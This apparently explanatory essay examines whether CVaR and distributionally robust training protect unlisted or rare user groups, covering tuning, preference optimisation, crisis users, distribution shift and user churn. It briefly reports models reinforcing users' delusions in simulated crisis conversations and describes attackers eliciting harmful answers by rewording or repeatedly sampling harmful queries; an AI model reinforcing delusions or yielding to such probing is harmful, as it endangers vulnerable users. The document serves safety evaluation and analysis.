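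The ordinary model ranked the youngest patients by risk as poorly as the oldest. When one patient who died and one who survived are drawn at random from the same age group, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died 73% of the time, both in the oldest group and among patients aged 18 to 30 (although the estimate for the youngest is imprecise). The youngest patients' loss was low because few of them died. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the unavoidable part of the loss, which did less damage than the other versions of Group DRO but didn't beat ordinary training. They recommend collecting more data on the groups that need better predictions, or recording features that make the outcomes easier to predict. They caution that worst-case methods might still help with smaller datasets or simpler models.

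### When a network fits all its training data

Suppose a network is large enough to fit every training case with zero loss. Its CVaR on the training data is then also zero at every α, which is a perfect worst-case score, even if the network fails on most new members of a small group. Training on the worst losses can't correct this, because no training case has a higher loss than any other.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) goes further and shows that reweighting hardly affects which perfect fit training finds. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary average-loss training. The result covers both fixed weights and weights that change during training, as they do in most worst-case methods. It applies to linear models with more parameters than training cases and to very wide neural networks.

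In a linear model with squared error, the gradient for each case is a multiple of that case's input, so training can only move the parameters by adding multiples of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point that training can reach fits every case exactly. Ordinary training ends there. CVaR training weights the cases differently but ends at the same point if it drives the CVaR to zero, because the CVaR is never below the average loss, so every loss must then be zero too.

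For example, suppose a model with three parameters fits two cases, input (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and input (0, 1, 1) with target 0. Training from zero ends at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), whether the cases have equal weight or one has 100 times the weight of the other.

As Zhai explains in *Contextures*, the result assumes far more parameters than cases and training that continues until the loss approaches zero. A developer can avoid it by stopping early or penalising large parameters, since either can keep the model from fitting every case. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including work by Sagawa and others on Group DRO, in which reweighting needed this kind of regularisation to work. Similar limits may also help explain Duchi and Namkoong's good results on typed digits. Their classifier had about 45,000 parameters for 60,000 images, with a cap on the parameters' overall size, so it couldn't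 easily fit every image.

### The labels come back in tuning

A developer has to choose how early to stop training and how strong to make the penalty. *Just Train Twice* and *DORO* chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the worst group in a validation set with group labels, which a developer without group labels can't do.

To measure how much group labels matter for tuning, Liu and colleagues also chose the settings by average accuracy, which requires no such labels. CVaR's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA. Ordinary training did better (72.6% and 47.2%), but the comparison is unfair to CVaR because they had tuned ordinary training with group labels. Just Train Twice's accuracy fell at least as much, to 62.5% and 40.6%. Tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker penalties and longer training, which brings a network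 closer to fitting all its data.

With worst-case training, accuracy on the worst group depends heavily on when training stops. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues compared the models saved after each pass through the data. Worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 points between passes with CVaR and 9 points with ordinary training. They tried to select models without labels, for example by choosing the one with the lowest CVaR, but found no satisfactory rule.

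A few group labels can be enough. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with a validation set of about 120 labelled photographs, but only 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA it reached 82.2% with 993 labelled photographs, only about nine of which would be blond men if the mix matched the training data. So "without group labels" in this literature often means without group labels on the training data. Labelling a small validation set takes much less work, but somebody has to know in advance which groups to look for. The minimum-mass guarantee was meant to remove that requirement.

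Duchi and Namkoong suggest a substitute that needs no group labels. The developer sorts the cases by outcome, splits them into five equal groups, and picks the settings with the lowest loss on the worst group. In their simulations, this improved results for the hidden minority with little harm to the average. It should work best when the neglected group has unusual outcomes, and it would do little for a group spread evenly across the five.

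The size of a group can be easier to learn than who belongs to it. *Alpha and Prejudice* describes a survey in which each person tosses a coin before answering whether they belong to the group. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. If a share β of people say yes, the group's share is about 2β − 1/2, so 30% saying yes implies a group of 10%. Nobody's answer reveals their membership with certainty. The survey gives the developer a value for α, but it doesn't show which of two trained models serves the group better.

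### Finding the groups first

Research since 2025 has mostly used high losses to find groups, as Just Train Twice did, instead of minimising the worst losses directly. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) describes the common approach, in which the developer trains an ordinary model, uses its mistakes or confidence to guess each example's group, and then rebalances the data or applies a robust training method to the guessed groups. Other methods generate artificial examples of the minority.

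Some of these methods may also need fewer labels for tuning. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports a method that uses no group labels and consistently beats Just Train Twice, which needs them for model selection. The new method is competitive with retraining the last layer on group-balanced data, and beats it on MultiNLI. Gourabathina and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining only the last layer helped neglected groups without explicit labels.

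These methods give up the original guarantee. A bound on the CVaR of the true distribution covers every subgroup of mass α, but a method that guesses groups protects only the ones it finds. If the first model's mistakes don't reveal a group, there is no particular reason to expect the second model to do better on it. To get the guarantee back, a developer has to compute the finished model's CVaR on fresh data.

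The standard benchmarks may also be too easy. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) re-split standard datasets so that the minority in the test data differed somewhat from the minority in the training data. Existing robust methods consistently failed in this setting. The method Jo and colleagues propose does much better but requires group labels.

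### Human preferences

The same question arises when developers tune language models on human judgements. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. If most of these people have similar preferences, the average loss can be low even when the model serves everyone else badly.

The methods that address this directly use known groups. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a version of DPO that puts more weight on whichever demographic group has the highest loss. According to the survey, this method narrowed the gap in loss between the best-served and worst-served groups by 34% without changing the average win rate. *TPO* (2026) also uses preference data in which each comparison is labelled with a group. It criticises Group DRO for assuming that the prompts and preferences within each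 group stay the same.

Several methods that need no group labels address a different problem, unreliable preference judgements. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that human preferences are inherently noisy and that collecting more data is unlikely to change this. It therefore guards against errors in the recorded preference for each pair of answers. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) does the same for rankings of several answers, using a total variation ball around each ranking. Neither method bounds the loss of an unknown group of users. The most direct evidence on label-free CVaR training therefore still comes from the image and text classifiers of 2020 and 2021.

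Applying CVaR to preferences requires particular care. Suppose 90% of the people who compare answers prefer detailed ones and 10% prefer short ones. DPO uses a logistic loss, so the earlier calculation for mislabelled data applies, and CVaR at any α from 10% to 20% would lead the model to predict an even split instead of 90% for detailed answers. In DPO, predicting an even split means that tuning doesn't shift the model towards either kind of answer.

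If the 10% are a real community, this is the minimax compromise, and Group DRO with labels would reach it too. If they are careless annotators, the training has discarded a clear preference shared by everyone who was paying attention. The comparisons look the same in both cases, but the developer could distinguish the cases by recording who made each judgement, without asking about demographics, because people who really prefer short answers will choose them consistently.

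## Does a minimum-mass guarantee match safety concerns about rare users and contexts?

A minimum-mass guarantee matches some safety concerns about rare users and contexts. A limit on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) suits ordinary errors well when they fall mostly on some sizeable part of the population. But the guarantee is weak or absent for many worries about AI assistants, which concern a tiny share of users, harm that builds up over many conversations, or one disastrous answer.

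The argument for using a minimum-mass guarantee as a safety standard is that it covers every group, whether or not anyone has listed it. Serious harm often falls on people in unlisted groups, so by this argument a model that meets the guarantee is safe for them too.

Good evidence suggests that serious harm falls on unlisted groups. Almost three years after ChatGPT became available, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

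Even a listed group may barely appear in the test data. According to *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), 73 queries in a large collection of health benchmarks mentioned suicidal ideation (0.39%) and 36 mentioned self-harm (0.19%). Only 9 of the 73 came from conversational benchmarks, which most resemble the way people use chatbots. Even combined, the two topics make up less than 1% of the collection, so a guarantee computed on it at α = 1% would not directly cover them.

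The weak point is the claim that the guarantee covers every group. It covers every group of mass at least α.

### A thousandth of a billion users

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At α = 0.1%, the smallest group the guarantee directly covers is therefore about a million people. Because α is a share of users, this minimum grows with the service. It was about 900,000 in February 2026, when OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users.

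OpenAI's most recent published estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis date from October 2025.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

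The categories overlap, and the message figure for suicide uses a broader definition that includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people who seek emotional support from chatbots, still cites the 0.15% estimate.

At α = 10%, the level used in most of the examples so far, the guarantee does not directly cover any of these groups. At α = 0.1%, it directly covers the two larger groups, but not the 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

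OpenAI warns that these estimated shares may change materially, because detectors for rare conditions produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of affected users and 99% of unaffected ones. If 700 of a million users were affected, it would flag 693 of them and about 10,000 unaffected users, so only about 6% of flagged users would be affected.

### What the bound implies for smaller groups

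A group below the minimum mass still gets some protection if losses are never negative. Take a group Q of mass β, smaller than α, and add other cases until the combined group has mass α. Q makes up β/α of the combined group, and the added cases cannot bring the total loss down. The combined group's average loss is therefore at least (β/α) × E_Q[ℓ], and it is at most CVaR_α. Rearranging gives

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (α/β) × CVaR_α.

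Suppose an operator has certified a failure rate of at most 5% at α = 0.1%. For a group that makes up 0.07% of the population, the implied limit on the failure rate is 7.1%, which is still useful. For a group of 0.01%, it is 50%. At 0.005%, or 50,000 people in a billion, it reaches 100% and gives no information. If the operator has instead certified 5% at α = 10%, the implied limit reaches 100% for groups of 0.5%, so it gives no information about any of the three groups in the table.

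The CVaR alone gives no tighter limit. If a group makes up 0.01% of the population, and a model fails half of that group and nobody else, the CVaR at 0.1% is exactly 5%.

Recent tests show how much can go wrong for groups smaller than the minimum mass. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for three older models.

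Imagine two services with a billion users each, where 0.07% of users are at risk of this failure and nothing else ever goes wrong. The first fails 2% of those at risk and the second fails 36%. Their CVaRs at α = 10% are 0.014% and 0.25%, so both would easily meet a limit of 1%. But the first service fails 14,000 people and the second 252,000. (The rates for real users may be quite different, since Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases.)

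The operator could lower α to 0.07% to match it to a known group's share, as Li and colleagues suggest. Limiting the group's failure rate to 5% would then require an overall failure rate below about 1 in 29,000, and certifying that would take about 86,000 random trials without a failure. If the group's true share were half the estimate, the limit on its failure rate would be 10% instead of 5%.

As shown earlier, testing a known group directly takes only 59 clean trials. OpenAI and Transluce used such targeted tests. The minimum-mass guarantee is meant for groups that nobody has thought of, but it protects them less the rarer they are.

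### Requests, conversations or people

Mass can be measured as a share of requests, conversations or people, and the choice can determine whether a group is covered. In OpenAI's figures, possible signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among users as among messages, because a few messages in a week can be enough for a user to be counted. With a minimum mass of α = 0.05%, the guarantee covers this group directly if the operator counts users, but not if it counts messages.

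Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user.

The size of a rare group also depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose the same people use a service every week of the year, and 0.15% of them show signs of a crisis in any given week. The share who show signs at least once during the year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people do so every week, to 7.8%, if no one does so in more than one week.

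Counting requests gives more weight to heavy users. Suppose 900 people send 10 requests each, with a 20% failure rate, and 100 people send 910 each, with a 2% failure rate. Overall, 3.6% of requests fail. The light users are 90% of the people but send only 9% of the requests, so a guarantee at α = 10% does not directly cover them. If the operator instead computes a failure rate for each person and weights people equally, the average is 18.2% and the CVaR at 10% is 20%.

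Averaging over each person's requests makes sense for harms that simply add up, such as misheard words. For other harms, one failure is enough. If each use has a 0.1% chance of failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The table shows three ways to describe this model when everyone uses it 1,000 times.

| Unit | Loss | Average | CVaR at α = 10% |
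|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 if it fails | 0.1% | 1% |
| Person | Share of their requests that fail | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Person | 1 if any of their requests fails | 63% | 100% |

To keep a person's chance of any failure to 5% over 1,000 uses, the failure rate per use would have to be about 1 in 19,500.

The 63% depends on failures being independent. With the same 0.1% failure rate, every person could have exactly one failure, or one person in a thousand could have every request fail. The CVaR over requests is 1% in either case, so the operator can't tell from it whether the model has failed everybody or only a few people.

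Some harms don't show up in any single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases where one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks harmless by itself. An evaluator who scored each conversation separately could give both a loss of zero. Sharma and colleagues looked only at single transcripts, for privacy reasons, and they argue that the problems they studied compound when repeated.

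For harms like these, loss has to be measured per person, and whoever scores it needs to see that person's history. OpenAI now has a model write short notes on earlier safety-relevant conversations and keeps them for a limited time. It reports that this work improved safe responses by 39% in difficult suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations. An outside evaluator would need similar access to histories, which is hard to reconcile with users' privacy.

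The loss also has to measure the harm in question. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. If an operator used dissatisfaction as the loss, many of these conversations would have low losses, and no choice of α would put them in the worst-case tail.

### Frequent small harms and rare catastrophes

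A limit on a group's average loss still allows very serious harm to one member. Suppose an operator scores a poor answer as a loss of 10 and very serious harm as 1,000 or more. Models D, E and F produce the following harms in a million conversations, and every other conversation has a loss of zero.

| Model | Harms per million conversations | CVaR at α = 10% | Chance of a loss above 100 | Largest loss |
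|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50,000 losses of 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| E | 100 losses of 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| F | 1 loss of 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 10,000 |

CVaR ranks model F best and model D worst. A maximum-loss rule, which picks the model whose largest loss is smallest, reverses the order. If the chance of a loss above 100 must be at most 1 in 100,000, D and F pass and E fails.

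A smaller α can change the CVaR ranking. At α = 0.01%, the CVaRs of D, E and F are 10, 1,000 and 100, so E is the worst, as it is under the cap. When α is one in a million, they are 10, 1,000 and 10,000, which is the maximum-loss order. Löhr and colleagues describe the same limit for their own decision rule, which approaches Abraham Wald's minimax rule as the tail share approaches zero. The minimax rule chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. They also say that a medical treatment policy should guarantee that no individual patient has a worst-case outcome. CVaR at a fixed positive α cannot guarantee this.

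People who suffer catastrophes are a small group, so the formula for small groups shows how many catastrophes a CVaR limit allows. If each has a loss of at least 1,000 and their mass is β, then β is at most α × CVaR_α / 1,000. A limit of 5 at α = 10% therefore allows up to 500 catastrophes per million conversations. A model with 500 losses of 1,000 per million conversations and no other harm has the same CVaR as D, whose worst result is a poor answer.

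CVaR also requires the operator to put all harms on one scale. Scoring a poor answer as 10 and a catastrophe as 1,000 means that a hundred poor answers are as bad as one catastrophe, and many people would say that no number of poor answers is that bad.

A cap on the probability of severe harm needs no exchange rate, since the operator only has to define what counts as severe. It is equivalent to a limit on a quantile, because at most a share ε of cases have a loss above t exactly when the (1 − ε)-quantile is at most t. But whether a system meets the cap does not depend on how far a loss exceeds the threshold. If F's one catastrophe had a loss of 10 million, F would still pass, while its CVaR at α = 10% would rise from 0.1 to 100.

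The maximum-loss rule ignores how often a loss occurs. Any assistant that converses freely can probably give somebody a fatal answer, so all such assistants may have the same maximum loss. The rule then gives no reason to choose the one that gives fatal answers least often.

An operator can combine the rules by using CVaR for everyday errors and a separate cap on the rate of each kind of severe harm. Certifying a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 random trials without a single severe harm.

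### The worst-off and everyone else

All these rules assume that the people who fare worst deserve special weight. Hashimoto and colleagues defend this by treating accuracy as a resource that a developer distributes among users and applying John Rawls's difference principle. Rawls thought an arrangement that favours the worst-off would also be stable, because minorities would consent to it and try to maintain it. Users of a service can leave if it works badly for them.

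CVaR is closer to Rawls's own version of the principle than a maximum-loss rule is. He gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, which he did not limit to the very worst-off individuals.

The worst tenth of a model's cases is not a social group. For a speech recogniser, it can include a rich user whose accent causes transcription errors and leave out a poor user whose speech is transcribed perfectly. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection by J. E. J. Altham, who in 1973 criticised Rawls for focusing on an abstract worst-off group instead of on demographic groups or individuals. Defining subgroups by recorded attributes makes the worst-served group easier to recognise, but people badly served by one product aren't necessarily disadvantaged in society.

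An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) points out that Rawls's idea of fairness concerns society's basic structure, including its constitution, courts, economy and forms of property. A single model is at most a small part of that structure. *Towards Just AI Systems*, a forum post, adds that even if every model satisfies the difference principle separately, society as a whole may not.

Suppose everyone uses ten services once each, and every service fails 20% of the time for one tenth of people and 2% of the time for the rest. If the same tenth is affected every time, those people can expect two failures each and everyone else can expect 0.2. If each service fails a different tenth, everyone can expect 0.38. Each service has the same CVaR in both situations, so the certificates can't be used to tell whether one group bears most of the failures.

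Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that Rawls and utilitarians both overlook whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been. Otsuka defends the difference principle on grounds that do take account of this. Software updates can raise the same issue. Suppose an update lowers the failure rate for the worst-served tenth of users from 20% to 15%, but that tenth is now made up of different people. Those people may have had a failure rate of 2% the week before, and the improvement in CVaR does not address their complaint that the update made them worse off.

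Utilitarians object that helping the worst-off can require too much sacrifice from everyone else. Suppose two changes to the service in the running example would each lower the minority's failure rate to 15%.

| Option | Majority | Minority | Overall | Average squared rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 0.0044 |
| Change 1 | 4% | 15% | 5.1% | 0.0037 |
| Change 2 | 6% | 15% | 6.9% | 0.0055 |

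Someone who considers only the worst-off group would accept either change, but a utilitarian who counts every failure equally would reject both, because each adds more failures for the majority than it removes for the minority.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a utilitarian alternative to Rawls in which a given benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. The last column applies a simple version of this by squaring each person's failure rate, so a rise from 15% to 20% counts as more harm than a rise from 2% to 7%. By this measure, change 1 is an improvement and change 2 is not. Harsanyi and Rawls therefore disagree about whether any harm to the majority can be large enough to outweigh the minority's gain.

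The two versions of CVaR give different answers. For pass-or-fail losses, the raw-loss CVaR ranks models by their average loss, so it rejects both changes, as does the utilitarian who counts failures equally. When CVaR is computed with attributes that identify the minority, its value at α = 10% falls from 20% to 15% under either change, so it favors both, as the Rawlsian does. An operator who adopts CVaR for Rawlsian reasons therefore has to use the version with attributes.

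Hashimoto and colleagues also mention the objection that Rawls's theory requires extreme risk aversion. Someone choosing a model without knowing which of its users they will be could minimise their expected loss by picking the model with the lowest average loss, which is CVaR at α = 1. If they cared only about the worst position they could end up in, that would correspond to α close to zero. Intermediate values avoid both extremes, but choosing one is also a moral judgement about how much weight the worst-off should have.

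A minimum-mass guarantee does not by itself protect people who don't use the system. If an assistant encourages a user's plan to hurt someone, the victim is not one of the cases in P. The harm counts only if the operator includes it in the loss assigned to that user.

### Concerns that the guarantee fits

The guarantee fits best when an unlisted group could make up several per cent of users and the harm comes from many ordinary errors whose average fairly measures that harm. Speech recognition for people with an unrecorded mix of accents is a good example, because each misheard word does little harm and nobody needs to name the accents in advance. Translation quality and individually minor dosing errors are similar cases.

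A minimum-mass guarantee can also help within a rare context once someone has identified it. An operator can restrict P to conversations with users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and set α to 10% of those. In a service with a billion weekly users, this would protect unlisted subgroups of about 70,000 people. Certifying a 5% limit would take about 600 clean trials within the context, compared with about 860,000 random trials across the whole service.

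We have reason to expect unlisted subgroups in such contexts. While testing how models respond to suicidal users, Transluce found a problem it had not defined at the start. Recent models handled obvious crises much better than older ones, but they still helped with creative writing when details suggested it might be about the user's own suicide.

The test conversations must resemble real ones, though, or the certificate applies only to the simulation. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make its simulated users more realistic.

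## Does the guarantee hold when users or inputs change after deployment?

The guarantee holds when the mix of users changes, if the change is limited and the operator has allowed for it in advance. It doesn't cover kinds of input that could never have appeared in the original data, or an attacker who sends one failing prompt over and over. The model can also change the mix of users, because users it serves badly tend to leave.

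### Inputs with probability zero

A divergence ball only reweights cases that P can produce. Suppose the service launches in a new country, and nobody has ever sent it a request in that country's language. The service could fail on every such request without breaking a guarantee under P, however small α is. The ball requires Q to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, which means that any set of cases with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

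A group can be missing from the test sample and still have positive probability under P. For example, a language used in one request in a million will probably not appear among 10,000 test requests. The true CVaR still accounts for it, and a valid certificate's sampling margin allows for the sample having missed it.

Whether a finite radius enforces absolute continuity depends on f. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, uses a general definition of divergence in which each unit of probability on cases that P never produces adds the limit of f(t)/t, as t grows, to the divergence. For chi-square and Kullback–Leibler this limit is infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains a distribution that puts weight on such cases. For total variation the limit is 1/2, so a ball of finite radius can contain one. For example, moving 1% of the probability from existing requests to the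 new language gives a total variation distance of 0.01.

A total variation ball therefore excludes new inputs only if we also require absolute continuity. The total variation figures given earlier rely on this requirement. Without it, the essential supremum in the formula becomes the highest loss on any possible input. For the ten losses used earlier, the bound at α = 25% is 13 with the requirement, but rises to 77 without it if some input outside the data has a loss of 100.

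When losses lie between 0 and 1, a small share of unseen requests does limited damage. Suppose requests of any other kind replace a share u of the original ones. The average excess over a threshold η rises by at most u, and the CVaR formula divides that average by α, so

CVaR_α after the change ≤ CVaR_α before the change + u/α.

If the new language makes up 1% of requests, the service's bound at α = 10% rises from 38% to at most 48%. Once the share of new requests, u, reaches α, they are numerous enough to count as a subgroup on their own, and the bound gives no information.

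### Moving cases to new inputs

Wasserstein balls do include distributions with new inputs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, argue for these balls partly because divergences ignore how similar two inputs are.

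Their example uses photographs, each summarised by how many pixels it has at each of 256 grey levels. A poor camera has recorded a low-contrast version of the true image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recorded image is 5.05 for the true image but only 2.33 for an image so dark that few details are visible. Any Kullback–Leibler ball large enough to contain the true image therefore contains the dark one too. The Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein ball can contain the true image and exclude the dark one.

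Under mild conditions, the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of radius δ is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + E_P[ max over x′ of (ℓ(x′) − λ d(x, x′)) ] },

where d is the distance between inputs and λ acts as a price per unit of distance. Each case x moves to whichever input x′ has the highest loss after paying for the journey. If the loss never changes by more than L per unit of distance, setting λ = L makes every move unprofitable, and the worst-case risk is at most the average loss plus Lδ.

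It is hard to find a distance for which L is small. For text, a reworded question should be close to the original. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked a language model to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. When the loss changes this much between questions that mean nearly the same thing, the bound is very loose even for a small Wasserstein ball.

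Wasserstein balls also handle group sizes poorly. Turning P into the distribution of the unrecorded tenth requires moving 90% of the probability from majority inputs to minority ones. If the two groups' inputs are far apart, the ball needs a large radius, which allows every other case to move too.

Some Wasserstein methods rule out changes in group size. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, audit fairness between known groups and set an infinite distance between people with different sensitive attributes or different correct labels. They prove that every distribution in their ball then keeps the original share of each combination of attribute and label. Their audit therefore covers new inputs within a group but not a doubling of the group's size. A divergence ball can cover that growth, although it doesn't cover new inputs.

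### A bounded change in the mix

Let P* be the distribution after deployment, and suppose it gives no case more than c times its weight under P. A subgroup Q of mass α under P* has a density ratio of at most 1/α relative to P*. Multiplying the two ratios gives

dQ/dP = (dQ/dP*) × (dP*/dP) ≤ c/α,

so Q is also a subgroup of P, with mass α/c. The CVaR at α/c under P therefore limits the loss of every subgroup of mass α after deployment. With c = 5 and α = 10%, the operator needs the CVaR at 2%.

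No lower limit holds in general. A permitted P* can give the worst 2% of the original cases five times their weight, so that they make up the worst 10% of the new traffic.

The table shows what this requires at α = 10%. The last column uses the earlier rule for tests with no failures, with 95% confidence and a limit of 5%.

| Largest weight increase, c | Mass needed under P | Bound for the service (3.8% fail) | Bound for a model with 0.1% failures | Clean trials needed |
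|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 10% | 38% | 1% | 600 |
| 2 | 5% | 76% | 2% | 1,200 |
| 5 | 2% | 100% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 100% | 20% | 12,000 |

For the service, the result is already useless at c = 5, because failures make up more than 2% of requests. Attributes help a lot if they identify the unrecorded tenth. The bound is then 20% in every row, since no profile has a higher failure rate. But this version also assumes that the failure rate within each profile stays the same. A new virus variant could violate this assumption by changing the right treatment for patients whose records look just like last year's.

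The operator has to choose c by judgement, because past data can't show that a value will be high enough for next year. Past data can only rule out values that are too low. For example, if some context grew from 1% of requests to 5%, c had to be at least 5 to cover that change.

### An attacker with one failing prompt

An attacker chooses inputs instead of sampling them from P. Suppose one prompt always makes the model fail, no other prompt ever does, and that prompt accounts for one request in a billion under P. At α = 0.1%, the CVaR is only one in a million, but an attacker who finds the prompt and sends nothing else gets a failure every time.

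For this attacker, c is a billion. Lowering α to one in a billion would expose the prompt, but the attacker could then look for a rarer one, or for a string that has probability zero under P, so no fixed α is small enough for every such search.

The prompt doesn't have to cause a failure reliably, because the attacker can repeat it. Angell and colleagues gave several open models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each query once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries.

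The guarantee for other users weakens much less. If attackers replace 0.1% of requests, the inequality for unseen requests limits the rise in the bound at α = 10% to one percentage point, so an operator who watched only that bound could miss a successful attack.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues study a change that the model itself causes. In each round, the developer trains a model on the current users. Group k has an average loss of R_k, and a fraction ν(R_k) of the group stays, where ν falls as the loss rises. Then b_k new users join, so the group's expected size λ_k changes according to

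λ_k(next round) = λ_k × ν(R_k) + b_k.

The group's share of the next round's data is its size divided by the total.

If the loss stayed constant, the group's size would settle at b_k/(1 − ν(R_k)). Suppose two equally common groups try a service that fails the first 2% of the time and the second 20%, and the fraction of each group who leave each round equals its failure rate. The first group settles at 50 times its number of arrivals per round and the second at 5 times. The second group is then half of the newcomers but only 9% of the users, just too small for the guarantee to cover directly at α = 10%.

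Retraining can increase the imbalance. In one example from the paper, a model picks a single number θ for two groups, one that wants −1 and one that wants 1. Each group's loss is the squared distance between θ and the number it wants, and a fraction e^(−loss) of the group stays. If the groups are equally large, average-loss training picks θ = 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and their sizes stay equal.

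If the second group is larger by a small fraction ε and the first is smaller by ε, average-loss training moves θ to ε. This lowers the second group's loss to about 1 − 2ε and raises its retention by a fraction of 2ε. Since the group was already larger by ε, its excess among the users who stay is 3ε. Those users make up 1/e of each group, and the new arrivals are balanced, so the imbalance in the next round is 3ε/e, or about 1.10ε. The imbalance grows by about 10% per round while it is small, and it keeps growing until θ is practically at the larger group's number. The smaller group's loss is then close to 4, and fewer than 2% of its members stay from one round to the next.

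If the model is trained on CVaR instead, the best choice remains θ = 0 as long as each group has a mass of at least α, because the CVaR is then the higher of the two groups' losses. Both groups keep the same fraction of their members, and the imbalance shrinks to ε/e, about 0.37ε.

Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition for K equally large groups with the same loss R, when the loss is strongly convex. Average-loss training is unstable if

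M > K × (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)),

where M measures how strongly a shift in the groups' shares makes training favour one group over another. The right-hand side is large when many users leave and newcomers replace them, since imbalances then fade quickly, or when retention hardly depends on the loss. In the example M is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4. If the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, average-loss training jumps to the larger group's number at the slightest imbalance, whatever the retention function.

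### Keeping every group above the minimum mass

The single-round guarantee carries over to later rounds only if every group stays above α. Hashimoto and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Let β_k be group k's share of the new arrivals and ν_max an upper limit on any group's retention. If the group's current share and β_k are both above α, its share stays above α when

ν(R_k) ≥ 1 − (1 − ν_max) × β_k/α.

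The proof also assumes that the total number of users is no higher than the level it would settle at if every group had retention ν_max.

For example, if α = 10%, ν_max = 90% and a group supplies 15% of new users, at least 85% of its members must stay each round. If the fraction who leave equals the loss, the group's loss cannot exceed 15%. An operator who knows that every group supplies at least 15% of new users can therefore protect them all by keeping the worst-case risk at or below 15%, without knowing who belongs to which group.

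Training minimises the worst-case risk, but the minimum may still be above 15%. The operator would also need to know the retention function and the arrivals, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice. Their analysis also assumes that arrivals stay constant. If dissatisfied users warn their friends, fewer members of the group will join, and β_k could fall below α even if the model improves.

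### A simulation and an autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation with two groups, each gaining 1,000 new users per round. One straight boundary classified both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone was only 50% accurate on the other. The minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs with average-loss training, but stayed at about 80% with chi-square training. When the minority made up only 1% of the data, its accuracy under chi-square training was still 75%.

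In the second test, people used autocomplete systems built from simple next-word predictors. The researchers trained the predictors on 366,361 tweets, which earlier work had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained one system with each method on each of five mixes of the two dialects, ten systems in all. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would use such a system for their own writing. The researchers assigned 50 workers to each combination of system and dialect, for a total of 1,000.

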